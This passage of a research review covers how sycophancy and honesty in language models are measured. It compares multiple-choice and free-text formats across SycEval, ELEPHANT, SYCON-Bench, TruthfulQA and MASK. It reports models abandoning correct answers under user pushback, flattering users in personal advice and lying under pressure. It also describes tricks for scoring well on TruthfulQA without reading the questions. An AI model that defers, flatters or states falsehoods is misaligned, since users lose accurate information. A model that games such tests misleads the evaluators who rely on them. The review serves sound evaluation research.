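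| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

BBQ questions describe a situation involving two people and ask, for example, which of them was reckless. In 32 of the 60 questions, the description doesn't give enough information to decide, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Models almost always wrote that answer.

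On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the models did better when given answer options, because they could recognize a right answer that they failed to produce unaided. Gringras examined 32 cases in which a model chose the right letter but got the open-ended version wrong. All 32 were confident wrong answers, not refusals. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 correctly picked weight loss as the advice for a patient, but in the open-ended version it ordered X-rays of the lower back. Three of the 50 open-ended questions still contained wording that referred to the missing options, and without them the gap shrinks to about 6 points.

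The negative gap on MMLU makes it unlikely that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, passes most answers regardless of quality. It could still be too lenient on sycophancy, because each type of question had its own grading instructions, and those for sycophancy may have been less strict than those for exam answers.

Multiple-choice scores can be wrong too. The early version of the paper reported a gap of 16.2 points on BBQ, which the revision reduced to 4.8. Written answers already scored about 99% in the early version, so nearly all of the correction was to the multiple-choice scores, even though multiple-choice answers are supposed to need no interpretation.

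The sycophancy gap between formats may not carry over to a product that removes the answer options during intermediate steps. Gringras also ran the 500 sycophancy questions through the system that splits each request into smaller questions and has the model choose a letter at the end. Opus 4.6, which gained most from free-form answers in the matched experiment, fell from 49.0% to 32.2% non-sycophantic, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus 4.6 scored 18.7% in the cases where the smaller questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, which were about half of the total, and 46.0% in the rest. The repetition may not have caused the lower score, because questions that invite it may be harder to answer without sycophancy anyway.

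### Pushback after the model has answered

Many tests of deference let the model answer and then challenge its answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded when a user disagreed with their answers to mathematics problems and medical questions. The objections came in four strengths: a bare "are you sure?", a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a made-up citation. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in 15% of all cases the model dropped a right one.

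Fanous and colleagues also varied when the objection came. Models gave way in 61.75% of cases when it came before their answer and 56.52% when it came after, which seemed to show that timing matters.

Gupta and colleagues audited the benchmark and found that the wording of the user's objection had changed along with its timing. A user who objects in advance has to name an answer to defend, but one who objects afterwards can just say that the model is wrong, as the benchmark's user did at the two weakest strengths. Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote the missing version, in which the user objects afterwards and also names an answer.

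Their multiple-choice results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, show why this matters. The follow rate was 28.2% when the user objected afterwards without naming an answer and 44.0% when the user objected in advance, so objecting early appeared to add 15.8 points. But when the user objected afterwards and named an answer, the follow rate was 77.1%:

effect of naming an answer = 77.1 − 28.2 = +48.9

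effect of objecting early = 44.0 − 77.1 = −33.1

When an answer was named in both versions, Llama gave in less if the objection came early, the opposite of the published result. Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other small models and in the benchmark's free-form setup, where a separate Qwen model wrote the objections and graded the replies.

| Model | Format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early |
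|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The free-form rows average over all four strengths. Naming an answer raised Llama's free-form follow rate by 49.5 points at the weakest strength and 47.5 at the next. At the two strongest, where the original wording already named an answer, the effect was about 5 points and not significant. The effects of naming range from 14.1 to 49.5 points, larger than most differences between models reported by this kind of benchmark.

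The two models tested in both formats differed in the same ways in each. Llama responded more strongly to a named answer than Qwen3-4B did, and only Llama gave way less to early objections. This is encouraging for using multiple choice to study what makes a model yield, as Yao and colleagues do, but it is weak evidence because two unrelated tests would put two models in the same order half the time.

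The effect sizes match less closely across formats than the table suggests. The multiple-choice runs used only the weakest objection, so the fair comparison is with free-form replies to the same objection. For Llama, the effects are then even closer, at 48.9 and 49.5 points. For Qwen3-4B, a further free-form experiment with this wording gives a follow rate of 25.5% without a named answer and 57.8% with one, an effect of 32 points compared with 14 in multiple choice. The table's near match for Qwen3-4B, 14.1 and 15.1 points, is partly a coincidence of averaging.

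### Higher rates of giving way in free text

In the audit, Qwen3-4B gave way in 4.7% of its multiple-choice answers and 35.6% of its free-form ones, but the two figures are hard to compare because the tests differed in more than format. They used different questions and different pushback. In the multiple-choice test the user named an answer and argued for it, while in the free-form test the user only asked whether the model was sure. The multiple-choice figure also covers only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and 88.5% of the free-form replies were cut off at the length limit.

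In other parts of the audit, the pushback has the same wording in both formats and asks for a concise reply, which allows a closer comparison. The next table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

| Model | Pushback | Multiple choice (%) | Free-form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bare objection | 29.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Objection that names an answer | 59.2 | 79.5 |
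| Qwen3-4B | Bare objection | 2.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Objection that names an answer | 1.0 | 57.9 |

Both models abandoned correct answers much more often in free text than in multiple choice. Llama's overall follow rates, which also count corrections of wrong answers, don't show this difference. They are nearly the same in the two formats (28.2% and 32.3% for the bare objection, 77.1% and 78.1% with an answer named).

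Qwen3-4B is more worrying for a tester because its multiple-choice results suggest that it almost never abandons a right answer, even when the user names another one. In free text, it abandoned right answers more than half the time.

Gupta and colleagues compare only the direction and rough size of effects across formats, not the rates, because the scoring differs. The multiple-choice questions came from general knowledge and science tests, and a program read the final letter. The free-form questions were the benchmark's mathematics and medical items. The model judge disagreed with the majority of the human labelers on 6 of 35 complete replies, almost always by marking a reply wrong that they considered right. That error largely cancels when both sides of a comparison are free-form, but here it inflates only the free-form column. Cut-off replies lower that column because they count as not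 giving way. Judge errors at that rate would be too few to explain Qwen3-4B's 57 points, though they might explain much of Llama's 20 to 25.

One experiment in the audit avoids these problems by changing only how much a model could write. The options stayed in view, the user argued for a wrong answer, and every run ended with a request for a final letter. In one version, the user told the model to reply to the argument with a single letter. In the other, the user added an irrelevant sentence of ordinary length. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, the single-letter instruction raised Llama's rate of giving way by 10.1 points and Qwen3-4B's by 2.6, but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 11.3. None of these differences was statistically significant, and their direction varied by model. The experiment was too small to detect any effect that room to write may have on its own.

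### Why the two studies disagree on level

Models looked less deferential in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones in Gringras's experiment, but more deferential in the audit. The most likely reason is that the two tests treat a noncommittal reply differently. When a user asks for an opinion, a model writing freely can set out both sides, which the judge counts as not deferring, whereas two lettered options force it to side with or against the user. When a user disputes a fact, setting out both sides doesn't help, because the judge checks whether the model still gives the right answer it gave before the objection.

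Lettered options may also help a model keep a right answer, because the answer is still on the page and the model only has to choose its letter again. In free text, the model has to restate the answer or work it out again, and it can make mistakes that have little to do with the user. The exam results in Gringras's study fit this explanation, since removing the options lowered scores even when no user pushed back. Some of the free-text answers counted as deference in the audit may therefore be ordinary errors made after a prompt to think again.

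Differences in the questions and models also contribute to the gap. A model changes its answer more easily when that answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, and Qwen3-4B's margin may well have been smaller on the mathematics and medical questions than on the multiple-choice ones. Its near-zero rate with options would then reflect easy questions as much as the format. The models in the audit were also far smaller than those Gringras tested.

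Only Gringras asked the same questions in both formats, so only the 19.6 points strictly estimate a format gap, and only for opinion questions asked once. Adding those points to the score from a factual pushback test would probably correct it in the wrong direction. To measure the gap for factual pushback, someone would have to ask questions with known answers, raise the same objection with and without answer options, and grade both sets of replies against the same reference. A third set of runs, in which the user asks the model to check its answer but doesn't disagree with it, would show how many right answers the model abandons without pressure to defer.

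## Deference in personal advice, and whether factual tests predict it

Gringras tested opinions, and Gupta and colleagues tested facts. Cheng and colleagues built ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy that covers personal advice, and ran it on 11 models.

### How ELEPHANT scores advice

The benchmark has four datasets. The first contains 3,027 requests for advice, each with a human reply. The second has 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers blamed the poster in all 2,000, and the top-voted comment serves as the human reply. The third has 3,777 statements from another forum that contain questionable assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The fourth has 1,591 pairs of posts about the same conflict. Readers had judged that the original poster in each pair was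 not in the wrong, and GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's point of view.

GPT-4o also judges whether each written reply validates the user's feelings or perspective, is indirect (hedged or vague where it could give clear guidance), and accepts the user's framing. The pairs measure a fourth behavior, moral sycophancy, which means taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side the user is on.

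People also reassure each other and hedge, so the score for each of the three written behaviors is a difference:

score = share of model replies with the behavior − share of human replies with it

A score of zero means the model shows the behavior as often as people do. The table gives the average rates on general requests for advice.

| Behavior | Models (%) | People (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
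| Validation | 72 | 22 | 50 |
| Indirectness | 84 | 21 | 63 |
| Acceptance of framing | 88 | 60 | 28 |

The differences are about as large on posts where readers had blamed the poster, averaging 46 points. The statements with questionable assumptions have no human replies, so Cheng and colleagues set the baseline at 50%. Models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases.

To check GPT-4o's labels, three annotators labeled 150 replies for each behavior. The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of at least 0.70, and GPT-4o matched their majority label at least 83% of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.65. GPT-4o therefore detects these behaviors nearly as consistently as people do, though a reply can show all of them and still be good advice.

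Even within ELEPHANT, a model's score on one set of requests only weakly predicts its score on another, although the behavior, judge and answer format are the same in both. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest excess of validation on the general requests (29 points) and the second largest on the blamed posters (71 points). Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two validation scores is 0.21, or 0.53 without Qwen. A factual test that had a correlation of 0.5 with flattery would therefore predict it about as well as one set of advice questions predicts another.

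### One-word verdicts and written replies

ELEPHANT's main test of moral sycophancy is itself a forced choice, since the model must judge each side's story using one of the forum's two verdicts, "at fault" or "not at fault". Models cleared both sides 48% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

The 2025 version of the study allows such verdicts to be compared with prose. Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 4,000 forum posts. Readers had blamed the poster in half of them and cleared the poster in the other half. Each model answered every post once with a one-word verdict and once in free prose, and GPT-4o classified whether the prose implied that the poster had done anything wrong. The table shows how often each model cleared a poster whom readers had blamed. A negative format gap means less deference in prose.

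| Model | One-word verdict (%) | Prose (%) | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65 | 38 | −27 |
| Mistral-24B | 56 | 34 | −22 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 36 | −16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 | 46 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44 | 49 | +5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 | 40 | +3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 34 | 49 | +15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 26 | +8 |
| Average | 44 | 40 | −4 |

Average deference is similar in the two formats, but the models rank differently. Gemini is the least deferential in both, while the order of the other seven nearly reverses. Llama-4-Scout has the second-lowest rate in one-word verdicts but ties for the highest in prose. The rank correlation across the eight models is −0.17, compared with 0.8 for the five models in Gringras's experiment. Eight models are still too few to show how verdicts and prose relate in general. But each rate is based on 2,000 posts, with a margin of error of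 about two points, so the change of order among these eight is not sampling noise.

Some of the difference between written replies and one-word answers may come from the scoring. The judge counted a written reply as blaming the poster if it acknowledged any wrongdoing, so "you could have been kinder, but your reaction makes sense" would count as blame. Cheng and colleagues chose this rule to avoid overstating sycophancy. It makes models that mix mild criticism with reassurance score as less sycophantic, but those models may have to pick "not at fault" when limited to one word.

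Overall accuracy, which also counts the posters whom readers had cleared, ranks the models very similarly in the two formats, with a correlation of 0.87. GPT-4o was right on 72% of posts in both. It blamed 5% of the cleared posters in one-word verdicts and 21% in prose, so it was harsher on everyone in prose. A model's ability to tell who was at fault seems to carry over between formats, but its readiness to let people off, which a test of deference is supposed to measure, does not.

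### Giving way over several turns

ELEPHANT scores single replies. SYCON-Bench, which Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, follows a model through five turns of written conversation. At each turn, GPT-4o judges whether the reply still holds the position the model is supposed to hold. Two measures come out of this:

turn of flip = the number of turns the model holds out before it first gives way

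number of flips = how many times its stance changes from one reply to the next

If a model holds its position for two turns, gives way on the third, recovers and then gives way again, its turn of flip is 2 and its number of flips is 3. A model that gives way on the third turn and does not recover has the same turn of flip but only one flip. Both measures are averaged over many conversations.

The benchmark has three scenarios. In 100 debates, the model receives a stance and instructions to defend it, and the user disagrees four times without giving a reason. In 200 conversations, the user's question presupposes a stereotype, which the user then supports with personal experience, other people's experience, outside evidence and a claim that the trait is innate. In another 200, the question contains a false factual premise, which the user keeps repeating. Hong and colleagues report the number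 of flips only for the debates, because the model has no assigned stance in the other scenarios.

GPT-4o held out for an average of 4.67 turns in the debates, 2.92 on false premises and 1.23 on stereotypes. A tester who had seen only the debates would have overestimated its resistance in the other two scenarios. Across the 11 chat and reasoning models, the rank correlations are 0.64 between debates and false premises, 0.52 between false premises and stereotypes, and 0.47 between debates and stereotypes. Models that yielded sooner in one scenario therefore tended to yield sooner in the others, partly because two of the smallest models, from the Qwen and Llama families, did badly in nearly everything. The debates also measure how well a model follows an instruction to defend a side, and few people asking for advice would give that instruction.

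A flip can also be the right response. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) applied SYCON-Bench's measure to 55 conversations from its own benchmark, in which the user brings new evidence. The model flipped in 25, and the judge considered the change justified in 14 of those. In 9 of the 30 conversations without a flip, the model accommodated the user from start to finish, so there was no change to count.

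Longer conversations are still necessary because much deference appears late, as Nogueira and colleagues found. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user press eight recent models through five exchanges, 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply. Similarly, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's data on real conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with user pushback and 9% of those without.

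### Does yielding on facts predict flattery?

The most cited evidence that factual tests don't predict deference in personal advice is that Gemini's ranking reverses between two benchmarks. In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues found that Gemini gave way most often (62.47%) and ChatGPT-4o least often (56.71%). In ELEPHANT, Gemini is the least sycophantic model overall and GPT-4o is one of the most. Both benchmarks use open-ended answers, so a multiple-choice format can't explain the disagreement. The rankings differ because abandoning an answer when challenged is a different behavior from reassuring someone about a quarrel.

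The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, although the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' study lists Flash for both tests. Only three of SycEval's models have counterparts in ELEPHANT, and SycEval's highest and lowest rates are less than six points apart. Most of the changed answers were corrections, so Gemini may have had the highest rate partly because it accepted corrections more readily. The rates also depend on the grader. When Pulipaka and colleagues replicated SycEval, one grader marked 93 answers as sycophantic and another marked 40 of the same answers.

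Gemini's low score also does not extend to every Gemini model. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had models respond to personal and workplace conflicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most validating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest sycophancy rate of the eight models in *FIGS*, at 64.4%.

A better comparison would run both kinds of test on the same models, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models whose developers had released versions from successive stages of training. They used the written-advice part of ELEPHANT, the 2022 opinion questions, which give the model two options, and SycEval's challenges, counting only cases where the model abandoned a right answer. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses from the base model,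 the model after instruction tuning (training on example requests and replies) and the finished assistant.

| Model | Abandoning right answers | Two-option opinions | Written advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

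Instruction tuning made all three models better at keeping right answers and much more sycophantic in advice. A developer who tracked only the factual test would have concluded that deference was falling. Scores on the two-option opinion test rose along with the advice scores, even though its format is less like advice than SycEval's free-form conversations. Here, at least, the subject of the questions mattered more than the answer format.

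The opposite trends have fairly ordinary explanations. A base model may lose a right answer because it converses badly, and it seldom writes in the reassuring style of an assistant. After instruction tuning, the factual and advice scores moved in the same direction in all three models, down in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and up in OLMo 3, although the advice scores changed by less than three points. Among the finished assistants, OLMo 3 was the most sycophantic on both measures. Three models are too few to settle the question, but a factual test might still predict differences between finished assistants even if it misses how training changes advice.

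Syco-bench compares four tests across a larger set of assistants. They measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend, whether its position follows the user's, whether it favors an idea because the user had it, and whether it plays along with delusions. Its makers chart the correlations between the tests and call them "generally weak", and *PARROT* reports that they are below 0.3. Syco-bench's makers suggest that the tests may capture independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some don't capture it well.

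Noise is another possible reason. A test's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how well its scores would reproduce on a fresh set of similar questions, and it limits how strongly the test can correlate with anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two behaviors have a true correlation of 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only 0.3. Without reliability figures, a weak correlation can't show that two behaviors are separate.

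Experiments avoid much of this problem when they change one behavior and measure the effect on the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Ye and colleagues, found that a model represents agreeing with a user separately from praising a user. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they could strengthen or weaken each independently. Instructions can have similarly selective effects. In SYCON-Bench, replacing a prompt that encouraged independent thinking with one that told the model not to be sycophantic raised GPT-4o's resistance to stereotypes from 1.49 turns to 2.97. The same replacement changed no model's score on false premises by more than 0.16 turns.

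Even when two behaviors are separable, a fix for one sometimes carries over to the other, depending on the model and the intervention. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama models that other researchers had adjusted to be more truthful, using a method known to reduce agreement with false claims. In the 8B model, validation on general advice barely changed, going from 59 to 56 points above the human rate. In the 70B model it fell from 56 points to 18, but that model still cleared both sides of a dispute in 62% of pairs, down from 67%.

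Personal advice also differs from a quiz because a third person often has something to lose. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, turned 100 factual questions into bets between the user and a friend and asked models to name the winner in one word. All four models leaned toward the user when nobody else would lose. When the friend would lose the bet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large leaned against the user. A factual test that left out the friend would predict the wrong direction for those two models, even if it used the same questions and forced choice.

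### What researchers count as sycophancy

Most research has measured the kind of deference that is easiest to grade. Ye and colleagues classified 70 papers by whether they studied models favoring the user's position or the user as a person, and whether the models did so openly or by implication. The table shows how many papers studied each kind of behavior, and a paper can count more than once.

| | Claims that can be checked | Opinions and values | The user's abilities or character | The user's emotions |
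|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Open agreement with a false claim and SycEval both belong in the top left cell. ELEPHANT covers several of the less crowded cells. Ye and colleagues think this difference explains the reversed ranking, since developers now train models to withstand factual challenges, and that training does not necessarily make them less flattering.

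They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all the researchers considered sycophancy a significant problem. They rated abandoning a correct answer under pressure the most sycophantic behavior. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Explicit and implicit behaviors toward the user's position received similar ratings (1.13 and 1.20), but for behavior toward the user as a person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit ones 0.14.

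Individual researchers also disagreed widely. The reliability of one person's ratings was 0.18, while that of the whole group's average was 0.96. The average ranking of the behaviors is therefore stable, but a benchmark based on one researcher's idea of sycophancy may count behavior that another researcher would consider polite.

### Tact or sycophancy

This disagreement leads to the objection that some of what ELEPHANT counts as sycophancy may be tact. A good adviser might say that a situation sounds painful before explaining what the user did wrong, and ELEPHANT would count that reply as validation.

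Pulipaka and colleagues tested the objection with 50 ELEPHANT prompts. For each, they had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, write two replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One reached a conclusion that the facts supported, and the other simply endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's judge marked validation in all of the sound replies and 96% of the endorsements. Acceptance of the user's framing distinguished them much better, with the judge marking it in 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the endorsements.

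That distinction mostly disappeared when they varied the style. The table shows how often the judge marked each behavior in four of the six styles they tried, with 50 replies per style.

| Style of reply | Validation (%) | Indirectness (%) | Acceptance of framing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice, warm | 94 | 10 | 70 |
| Sound advice, cold | 8 | 0 | 76 |
| Sound advice, as tentative suggestions | 52 | 100 | 84 |
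| Flattering endorsement | 100 | 16 | 96 |

Validation mostly rises with warmth, and indirectness rises with hedging. Replies often accept the user's framing even when their advice is sound, because a reply can work within the user's goal without flattering them. Accepting the framing was also seven times as common in the warm, sound replies here as in the matched pairs, although both sets answered the same prompts and reached sound conclusions.

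A developer who trained a model to lower these scores could end up with a worse adviser. Pulipaka and colleagues had the same model write 200 replies that avoided sympathy and hedging and challenged the user's premise wherever possible. The judge marked validation in 2.5% of them and indirectness in none. One reply, to a user who feared that new coworkers would dismiss them for their looks, began "Stop treating your appearance as the main explanation". But 56.5% of the replies failed on a separate *FIGS* score for appropriate acknowledgment of the user. That figure depends on what the judge counts as good support. Pulipaka and colleagues do not claim that ELEPHANT ranks models wrongly or fails to detect the features it looks for.

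ELEPHANT partly answers the objection by measuring models against a human baseline, so a model that comforts people as often as human advisers do scores zero. But the baseline for the blamed posters comes from strangers on a forum known for blunt verdicts, and a friend or a counselor would probably be gentler. Cheng and colleagues accept that affirmation is sometimes appropriate and leave the ideal amount open.

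Testing a model with both sides of a dispute offers a stronger answer, though *FIGS* did not examine this. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* calls moral sycophancy the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgments. A model might be kind to both parties out of tact, but tact can't explain telling both that they did nothing wrong when one of them clearly did.

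However, clearing both sides may reflect leniency toward anyone whose story the model is given. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. They meant this as a remedy, but it also works as a control. GPT-4o cleared both sides in 40% of pairs in the first person and 35% in the third. The rate went from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B and from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. By this measure, at most five points depend on the user being the narrator. The true effect could be larger, because a model may still treat the person asking as the one in the story.

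The way the posts were rewritten creates another uncertainty. Under the published instruction, GPT-4o is supposed to replace the poster's question about their own guilt with "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" If a rewritten post ended that way, "not at fault" would clear the other person, and a model could consistently give that verdict on both versions. The problem does not affect every pair, since at least one published example still contains "Am I in the wrong".

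Written replies changed much more than verdicts when the story moved to the third person. The share of pairs in which the model validated both sides fell from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of that drop is to be expected, since a user who isn't in the story has less need of comfort. Even so, a tester who relied on the one-word verdicts would have missed most of the effect of the user's involvement on the advice.

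## Honesty tests with and without answer options

A model that agrees with a user's false belief may lack the correct information, or it may have that information and still contradict it. In the antibiotics case, better medical knowledge would fix only the first problem, so a developer needs a test that distinguishes the two.

A tester might ask neutrally whether antibiotics shorten a cold. If the options are "yes" and "no", a model that picks "no" can at least recognize the truth. Without options, the question shows whether the model says in its own words that they don't, and how firmly. To find out what the model would tell a user who hopes for a different answer, the tester has to ask again under pressure, with or without options, and compare the answer with the neutral one, much as a shift score does.

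### Three ways to score one question

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to catch false claims that models learn by imitating what people write. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is whether water can be turned into wine. For about half of the questions, Lin and colleagues tested drafts on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right.

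In the main version of the test, the model writes a full sentence and people judge whether it is truthful, meaning that it asserts nothing false. "No comment" counts as truthful by this definition, so the judges also record whether each answer is informative.

The multiple-choice versions use a list of reference answers. MC1 has one true answer and several false ones, and the model passes if it gives the true one the highest probability. MC2 can have several true answers and gives partial credit:

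MC2 score = total probability of the true answers ÷ total probability of all listed answers

The table applies this to the wine question. The second answer and the percentages are hypothetical.

| Listed answer | Status | Share of probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No, water cannot be turned into wine | True | 30 |
| No, that only happens in the Bible | True | 20 |
| Yes, Jesus turned water into wine | False | 35 |
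| Yes, miracles allow water to be turned into wine | False | 10 |
| Yes, water can be turned into wine | False | 5 |

MC1 would leave out the second answer, and the model would fail because it gives the answer about Jesus the highest probability. It would score 0.5 on MC2. If the same model had to write its own answer, it might say yes, say no or decline to comment, and neither multiple-choice score is enough to predict which.

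The best model that Lin and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3, wrote truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. But only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative, which a multiple-choice test can't measure. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones from the same family, whether they wrote answers or chose from a list, though that trend has since reversed.

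### Passing without the questions

Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each answer separately, so the model never saw the alternatives. Later testers often listed all the answers and asked the model to pick one, but the list itself can reveal the correct answer. For example, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine. If it were true that Jesus turned water into wine, the answer that water can be turned into wine would also be true. MC1 allows only one true answer, so the answer about Jesus must be wrong, and so must the one about miracles. Of the two that remain, "no" stands out because all the other listed answers are yeses.

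In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) combined these two tricks in a decision tree that applies each one and guesses from the smaller set of remaining answers. In theory, the tree gets 79.6% of questions right without seeing the questions, while random guessing gets 22.4%. The 79.6% figure comes from a sample of 256 questions and may be slightly too high because of a labeling error. When Gemini 1.5 Pro carried out the steps, the tree scored 66.6%.

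The benchmark's makers responded with a binary version, which Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) recommend over the old one in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Each question offers one true answer and one false answer. They chose the false answers by hand to express the misconception, and matched them to the true ones in form and length where they could. Nearly all models scored higher on the binary version than on the old one, so Evans and colleagues concluded that the old lists of answer options had not helped models much.

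That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a guess is also more likely to be right with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% on the binary version and about 69% on the old version. The old answer lists could raise its score by several points and it would still score higher on the binary version.

The binary version removes both tricks, which need at least three answers to work, but differences in style remain. Chandak and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the answers to half of the questions, without the questions, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time on the other half. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used only six features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of words. A simple statistical classifier fitted to these features sorted 68.9% of the answers correctly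 into true and false, where chance is 50%.

Negation matters most. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A rule that picks whichever answer opens with a negation, and guesses if both or neither do, would therefore have this expected score:

50% + (25% − 6%) ÷ 2 = 59.5%

Some imbalance is natural in a test about misconceptions, because "no" is often the right answer. But this imbalance would also raise the score of a model that habitually contradicts people, and a tester studying deference could mistake that habit for honesty.

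The classifiers show that the clues exist, but not that models rely on them. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave the binary version to six open models, which scored between 51 and 66%. That is below what a classifier achieves with the six features alone, so those models can't have been making full use of the clues. Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs that contributed most to the imbalance, leaving 476 of 790, and their classifier's score fell to 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked almost the same on the cleaned set as on the full one (a correlation of 0.915), though some agreement is automatic because the full set contains the cleaned one.

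### What two options leave out

Even without clues in the wording, the binary version wouldn't show what a model does when it doesn't know an answer. Two models that each know 60% of the answers would both score about 80% by guessing on the rest, even if in open-ended answers one admits what it doesn't know and the other states its guesses as facts.

Answer options also remove hedging, and omission is hard to catch in either format. If someone asks whether antibiotics will shorten a cold, a reply that most colds clear up within ten days is true but doesn't correct the false belief that antibiotics help. Judges of TruthfulQA's written version would have to rate this reply truthful, though they might mark it uninformative, and the binary version can't record it.

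The size and direction of the effect of answer options on TruthfulQA scores are also unsettled. The models Gringras tested did slightly better without options, but *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% accuracy for GPT-4o with options and 50% without.

### What models say under pressure

TruthfulQA gives a model no particular reason to say something it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that a tester can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Its pressure prompts do give the model a reason to answer falsely. For example, the model might have to write a statement for an official who wants poverty to look rare.

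The tester neutrally asks the model about the same fact three times, in separate conversations. For yes-or-no facts, the tester uses two related questions to check whether the answers are consistent. Ren and colleagues treat consistent answers as the model's belief, but leave open whether models believe things in the human sense. For some examples, the tester skips these questions because the prompt supplies the fact.

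A model judge then works out what each reply implies about the fact, and a program compares the results. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and one that matches it counts as honest. The remaining cases are evasive replies and facts on which the model has no consistent belief. The main score counts everything except lies:

honesty score = 100% − share of lies

Accuracy is a separate measure that compares a model's belief with the truth, so a model that states a false belief it holds is inaccurate but not dishonest. The table gives results for five of the models.

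| Model | Accuracy (%) | Honest (%) | Lie (%) | Evasive or no belief (%) | Honesty score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B told the truth about equally often, but Llama's honesty score is 16.5 points higher because more of its other replies were unclear. The small Llama 3.2 1B told the truth in only 13.9% of cases but has the highest honesty score in the study, because a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't consistently hold.

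This complicates the study's best-known finding, that larger models know more but aren't more honest. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The correlation with honesty weakens but stays negative when Ren and colleagues leave out cases where the model had no belief.

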